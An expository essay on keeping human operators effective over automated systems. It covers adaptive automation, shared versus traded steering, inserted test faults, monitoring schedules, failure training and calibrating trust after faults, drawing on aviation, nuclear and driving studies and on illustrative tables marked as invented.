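When a machine fails, operators can use their authority over it only if they are alert and in practice. Employers can keep them that way by giving them real or artificial work, but this gives up some of the savings that justified the automation. In *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US nuclear regulator, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) quote an estimate that labour makes up well over half of a nuclear plant's operating and maintenance costs. An owner who automates to cut those costs may be reluctant to pay people to do work the machine can do.

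### Short returns to manual control

The most direct way to keep operators involved is to hand the task back to them for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this in a flight simulation much like the one in the 1993 complacency experiment. Over three 30-minute sessions, participants monitored an automated engine-status task while doing manual tasks. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over the engine task for 10 minutes. In another group, only those who had been monitoring poorly did. Control groups left it automated throughout.

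All the groups detected few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. After the 10 minutes of manual control, both groups that had tried it detected significantly more. Manual control took up 10 of the 90 minutes, or 11 per cent of the working time, and less where only the poor monitors took over.

But an employer would struggle to identify the poor monitors in a real control room, because too few failures happen there to score people on. The experiment also followed people for only about 40 minutes afterwards, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

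A short period of manual control probably doesn't stop people from adjusting their attention to the automation's reliability. In a later experiment, 80 students used a similar simulation for 90 minutes, some with two manual sessions and some with automation throughout. Both groups looked at the automated task more when the automation never worked than when it always worked.

A computer can also decide when to hand work over, usually in response to poor performance or a high workload, which is called adaptive automation. In a 2009 experiment in which people supervised several unmanned vehicles, automated help came on only when a person's detection of changes fell below a threshold. People noticed more changes and reported less workload with this arrangement than with help that was always on.

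O'Hara and Higgins found that adaptive automation generally improved performance and operators' understanding of the automation. A smaller body of research suggested that it also helped operators recognise and recover from failures. O'Hara and Higgins add that these systems work better when they follow the kind of etiquette that human crew members use with each other. For example, a computer that hands back control of the fuel system while the captain is talking to air traffic control could do more harm than good.

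### Leaving part of the job to people

Designers can instead use an intermediate level of automation, which leaves people a permanent share of the work. Kaber and Endsley (2004) studied this approach combined with adaptive automation in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*. People had better situation awareness at intermediate levels, but this did not improve their performance, which was best with little automation. Awareness may still matter more when something fails.

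Which part of the job people keep also matters. NASA (2002) found that the benefit of adaptive automation depends on which stage of the task it applies to, such as taking in information or making decisions. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) likewise concludes that the value of dividing a task depends on the context and on how designers divide it. It calls automating "on every feasible occasion" a poor rule and warns against turning people into passive monitors when society will still hold them responsible.

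Saunders, Blundell and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for 'intelligent assistant' systems in future flight deck design*, tried one such division of work in a simulator. In the scenario, an engine overheats during cruise while one of the two pilots is incapacitated. An assistant program works through the engine checklist in that pilot's place and leaves the larger decisions to the other pilot. The display shows the program's next action with a countdown, and the pilot can stop the program before it acts.

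The pilot can veto most steps. The pilots who advised on the design thought that switching off the engine's master switch was too significant to leave to the program alone, and they wanted the program to involve the pilot in any action that affected the flight. This mixture makes sense if a wrong action would do little harm at most steps but serious harm at a few.

Four professional pilots tested the system in either six or eight scenarios. They disliked having a voice read out the program's actions, mainly because it could drown out other sounds and delay urgent tasks. Keeping pilots informed can therefore use up attention they need for flying. Saunders and colleagues ran the trial to find out what information pilots need, so it isn't evidence that informed pilots would catch more of the program's mistakes.

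### Steering together or taking turns

Under shared control, a person and a machine do a task at the same time, whereas under traded control they take turns. For example, a car can push the steering wheel gently towards the path it has calculated while the driver holds the wheel. The driver feels the push and can follow or resist it without switching the system off.

Supporters of shared control argue that drivers who can feel what the machine is doing will notice its limits sooner. They want to prevent accidents like the dive of China Airlines flight 006, in which nobody was holding the control wheel.

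In a 2008 simulator study by Flemisch and others, the automation failed without warning just before a curve, returning control to the driver. Drivers who had been sharing the steering with the car stayed in their lane, while everyone who had left the steering to the car drove off the road.

Shared steering helps less in ordinary driving. In a 2017 simulator study by Melman and others, drivers on a narrow road were on average 8.7 centimetres from the centre of the lane when they steered alone and 7.4 centimetres when they shared the steering. They also drove faster with shared steering, at 113.3 km/h instead of 105.7. A car at the higher speed has about 15 per cent more kinetic energy, and the added danger in a crash could easily outweigh the gain in accuracy. Weakening the system's push on the wheel above a set speed prevented the speeding.

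Critics object that keeping the driver involved also preserves the driver's mistakes. They point to a 2020 simulator study by Bhardwaj and others, in which cars had to swerve around a pedestrian. The automation usually steered correctly, but the researchers also programmed it to do nothing in some cases and to steer into oncoming traffic in others. From the results, the critics estimated what would happen if the automation were right in 99 per cent of emergencies and steered into traffic in the other 1 per cent:

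| Who steers | Expected collisions in 1,000 emergencies |
|---|---|
| The car alone | 10 |
| Both, with a strong push on the wheel | 55 |
| Both, with a weak push on the wheel | 228 |

They calculate that the car alone would do better even if it were right only 75 per cent of the time. Supporters of shared control reply that emergency steering is a special case. It acts when people are too slow to help, and nobody relies on it for ordinary driving, so it doesn't make drivers inattentive.

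Each experiment tested a situation that favored the approach it supported. Flemisch and others examined what happens after the automation fails but did not measure how often it fails. Bhardwaj and others used emergencies that leave a person very little time to react. An overall comparison would need to weight automation failures and such emergencies by how often each occurs on real roads.

Shared control also creates conflicts. If the driver wants to change lanes but the car's planned path stays in the lane, the driver and the automation push against each other. Petermeijer and others compared shared and traded control on a test track, where the car's planned path ran uncomfortably close to a parked car. Under traded control, drivers switched the automation off by taking over. Under shared control, they could correct the path with the automation on, but had to push against the wheel. The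 drivers preferred shared control in that situation.

Traded control seems better where the surroundings are simple and the car can give plenty of warning. For example, Mercedes-Benz launched a system that let drivers read the news, but only on certain motorway sections, at up to 60 km/h and with 10 seconds' notice before they had to take over. Shared control makes more sense where the system's limits are hard to predict and the driver may have only a moment to react. However, there is little evidence that holding the wheel keeps drivers attentive. Some drivers in Victor and colleagues' study crashed despite reminders to keep their hands on it.

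### Faults inserted as tests

An employer can also add artificial faults to make real ones seem less rare. Airports do this with X-ray screeners, who may search thousands of bags without finding a weapon. Software adds a picture of a weapon to the image of a real bag. Whether the screener reports the weapon or misses it, a message then explains that it was a test. Screeners get practice and feedback, and the airport learns which of them miss weapons.

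In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people searching for targets in cluttered pictures missed 7 per cent of them when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. In 2007, Wolfe and others found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people keep finding targets when they became rare again.

They also found that when targets were rare, people mainly became less willing to report one, not less able to tell it from clutter. Test weapons may therefore work mostly by making screeners readier to report something, which would reduce misses but also increase false alarms, so staff would have to open more bags.

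Test faults could also help in the hypothetical control room where an operator intervenes only once in 25 shifts. As before, the operator works 200 eight-hour shifts a year and meets eight real faults, spread evenly over ten kinds. Each test takes 10 minutes. The table shows the effect of different testing rates. All of these numbers are invented.

| Test faults | All faults per year | Practice with each kind per year | Time spent on tests per year | Share of faults that are real |
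|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0.8 times | none | 100% |
| One in five shifts | 48 | 4.8 times | 7 hours | 17% |
| One per shift | 208 | 21 times | 33 hours | 4% |
| Four per shift | 808 | 81 times | 133 hours | 1% |

One test every five shifts looks like the best choice. The operator would practise each kind of fault about every 11 weeks, and the tests would take 0.4 per cent of working time. More tests would give more practice, but real faults would become a tiny minority of the faults the operator sees, and the operator might stop taking faults seriously.

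Suppose that an operator deals with 60 per cent of real faults in time without tests, and 90 per cent with the practice that tests provide. If the operator never mistakes a real fault for a test, the number handled in time rises from 4.8 a year to 7.2. If the operator dismisses one real fault in 10 as a test, the number falls to about 6.5. If the operator dismisses one in three, the benefit of the tests disappears.

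Even at the lowest rate of testing, an operator who assumed that every fault was a test would be right five times out of six. The system should therefore not indicate beforehand whether a fault is a test, and operators should have to deal with every fault completely before they learn whether it was real, so that they gain nothing by guessing.

A real fault could also arise during a test. This would happen about once in 30 years with one test every five shifts, and about twice every three years with four tests per shift. The software would then have to end the test immediately. It would also have to keep the operator's response to a test from reaching the plant, where it could disturb a healthy process, without ever blocking the response to a real fault. This makes tests riskier in a control room than at an airport, where a false weapon usually delays a bag at worst.

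Operators who cared as much about catching tests as catching real faults would also check the machine more often. In the earlier model of checking, making faults six times as common shortens the best interval between checks by a factor of about 2.4. If operators had been checking too rarely, the extra checks would help. If they had already been checking at the best interval for real faults, the combined loss from checking and from missing real faults would rise by 43 per cent, and the tests would have to improve operators' skill enough to offset that rise.

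Test faults can avoid the loss of trust that Bainbridge expected from deliberate failures, as long as operators learn each time that the fault was artificial. Even an operator who mistook every test for a real failure would estimate this computer's reliability at 99.94 per cent instead of 99.99.

### Choosing when to watch

Some measures are meant to make monitoring easier without adding work. Satchell proposed a plan for managing cockpit monitoring until designers had developed technology that suited people better. He wanted to reduce the stress of staying vigilant and the ambiguity of the crew's roles. Two pilots both responsible for watching the same display may each assume the other is watching it. He took the phase of flight into account. He also expected that a system Boeing had put in the 747-400 to keep a check on the crew would prove unsatisfactory.

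A plan like this costs little because an airline can change who monitors what without changing the aircraft. It also fits Casner and Schooler's study, in which pilots monitored best during short, important and predictable periods.

*In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) suggests how to choose those periods. Barshi, a NASA researcher and pilot, imagines supervising a coffee machine overnight. You would need to know its steps and see which one it has reached. You could then set an alarm to wake you just before each change, so you could check that it happened correctly. Pilots can do something similar with the display that shows the autopilot's current mode.

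Barshi thinks a missed mode change probably contributed to the loss of Korean Air Lines flight 007 in 1983. The Boeing 747 stayed in a mode that held its heading instead of switching to the one that followed its planned route, and the pilots didn't notice. The plane strayed into Soviet airspace, where a fighter shot it down.

Watching at moments of change could catch an error like that, but it would miss a fault that develops between those moments, such as the failing engine on flight 006. For such faults, Barshi recommends "proper paranoia", which means remembering that even a very reliable machine may do something unexpected at any time. This advice is sensible but hard to follow when a machine has worked for years.

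### Training for failures

People may take a warning more seriously if they have seen the machine fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 people who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. A program diagnosed faults and recommended repairs, and participants could check its diagnosis against the raw data. Some of them had seen the program make mistakes during training.

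Those people checked significantly more of the data before accepting a diagnosis, but still didn't check everything they should have. Participants who followed a wrong recommendation had tended to check less than the others. The experiment had only 24 people and few wrong recommendations, so it is better evidence that the training changed how people checked than that it prevented mistakes. It also can't show whether the effect would last between annual training sessions.

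Training with simulated failures is easy to arrange because an instructor can make a simulated program fail at will. But trainees may learn to expect only the failures they have seen. A pilot who has practised with a dead engine may not think to check for one that is slowly losing power.

Operators also need to keep up their manual skills. In a 1958 experiment by Ammons and others, people learned to hold a model aeroplane steady and then went up to two years without practice. Those who came back after one or two years had lost some of their skill but recovered it in about 15 minutes. A short simulator session might therefore be enough to refresh an operator's skills, but an operator who has 60 seconds to deal with a fault doesn't have time to relearn them.

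Other research suggests that people forget the steps of a procedure more easily than continuous skills like steering. Practice should therefore focus on procedures for rare faults. Flying by hand in good weather is the easiest practice to arrange in an airliner, but it mostly exercises continuous skills, which people retain longer.

The US Federal Aviation Administration asked airlines in 2017 to "permit and encourage" manual flying when conditions allow, sometimes for an entire flight. Direct evidence that this helps is limited. A 2016 simulator study by Haslbeck and Hoermann found that short-haul pilots flew better by hand than long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings. But the two groups flew different types of aircraft, so practice may not explain the whole difference.

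### Restoring trust after a fault

After a failure, managers may want operators to trust the machine again. A message that makes people trust every machine more will help where engineers have fixed the fault and do harm where they haven't.

Suppose a repaired machine deserves a trust rating of 80 out of 100 and a still-faulty one deserves 40. After a failure, operators can't tell which they have. The table uses invented ratings to compare three things that might happen next.

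| What operators hear | Trust in the repaired machine | Trust in the faulty machine | Average distance from the right rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55 | 55 | 20 |
| An apology | 75 | 75 | 20 |
| An accurate diagnosis | 78 | 45 | 3.5 |

The apology raises trust by 20 points without making it better calibrated. An experimenter who measured only trust recovery would prefer the apology to the diagnosis, because average trust is 75 after the former and 61.5 after the latter. To find out whether a message helps, researchers need to test it both with machines that deserve trust and with machines that don't.

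Experiments on trust repair often measure only how much trust returns. In 2023, Esterwood and Robert reported an online experiment in which 240 people worked with a simulated robot that made three mistakes. The robot responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise to do better. None of these fully restored people's belief that the robot was trustworthy. People had good reason to be wary of a robot that kept making mistakes, though their wariness may count as a failure of repair.

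Timing also affects how well such messages work. Robinette, Howard and Wagner found in 2015 that an apology or promise from a robot guide in a simulated emergency did little immediately after the robot's mistake, but worked better when people were about to decide whether to follow the robot again. A well-timed apology would be useful if the robot had become reliable, but otherwise it could lead people the wrong way in a fire.

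Explanations are more promising because operators can learn from them when the fault will recur. A driver who has heard the explanation Kraus gave can trust the car on an empty road and watch it closely behind a white lorry. But Dzindolet and others found that an explanation can also lead people to trust a machine more than they should. Hearing that the cause has been found is reassuring even if nobody has done anything about it.

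The most honest way to restore trust is for the machine to work correctly for a long time while operators watch. If failures are independent, operators need to see about 3,000 correct decisions in a row to be 95 per cent confident that the machine fails less than once in 1,000 decisions, and about 30,000 to be equally confident that it fails less than once in 10,000.

A control-room computer that makes 400 decisions per shift could pass the easier test in seven and a half shifts. At 30 seconds per decision, an operator would spend 25 hours checking every decision made in that time. The harder test would take 75 shifts and 250 hours of checking.

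If the operator has switched the automation off, the computer can still make recommendations while the operator runs the plant by hand. This lets the operator compare the recommendations with their own decisions and gives them practice. But an operator who makes one error in 100 decisions will make about 30 errors during the easier test alone, so it would usually be better to let the computer act on decisions that are easy to reverse and have the operator check them.

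Software updates make the problem harder, because a new version may fail in ways the old one didn't. Seventy-five shifts is more than four months of work for this operator. If the supplier changes the software every month, the operator will never finish the longer test on any version.
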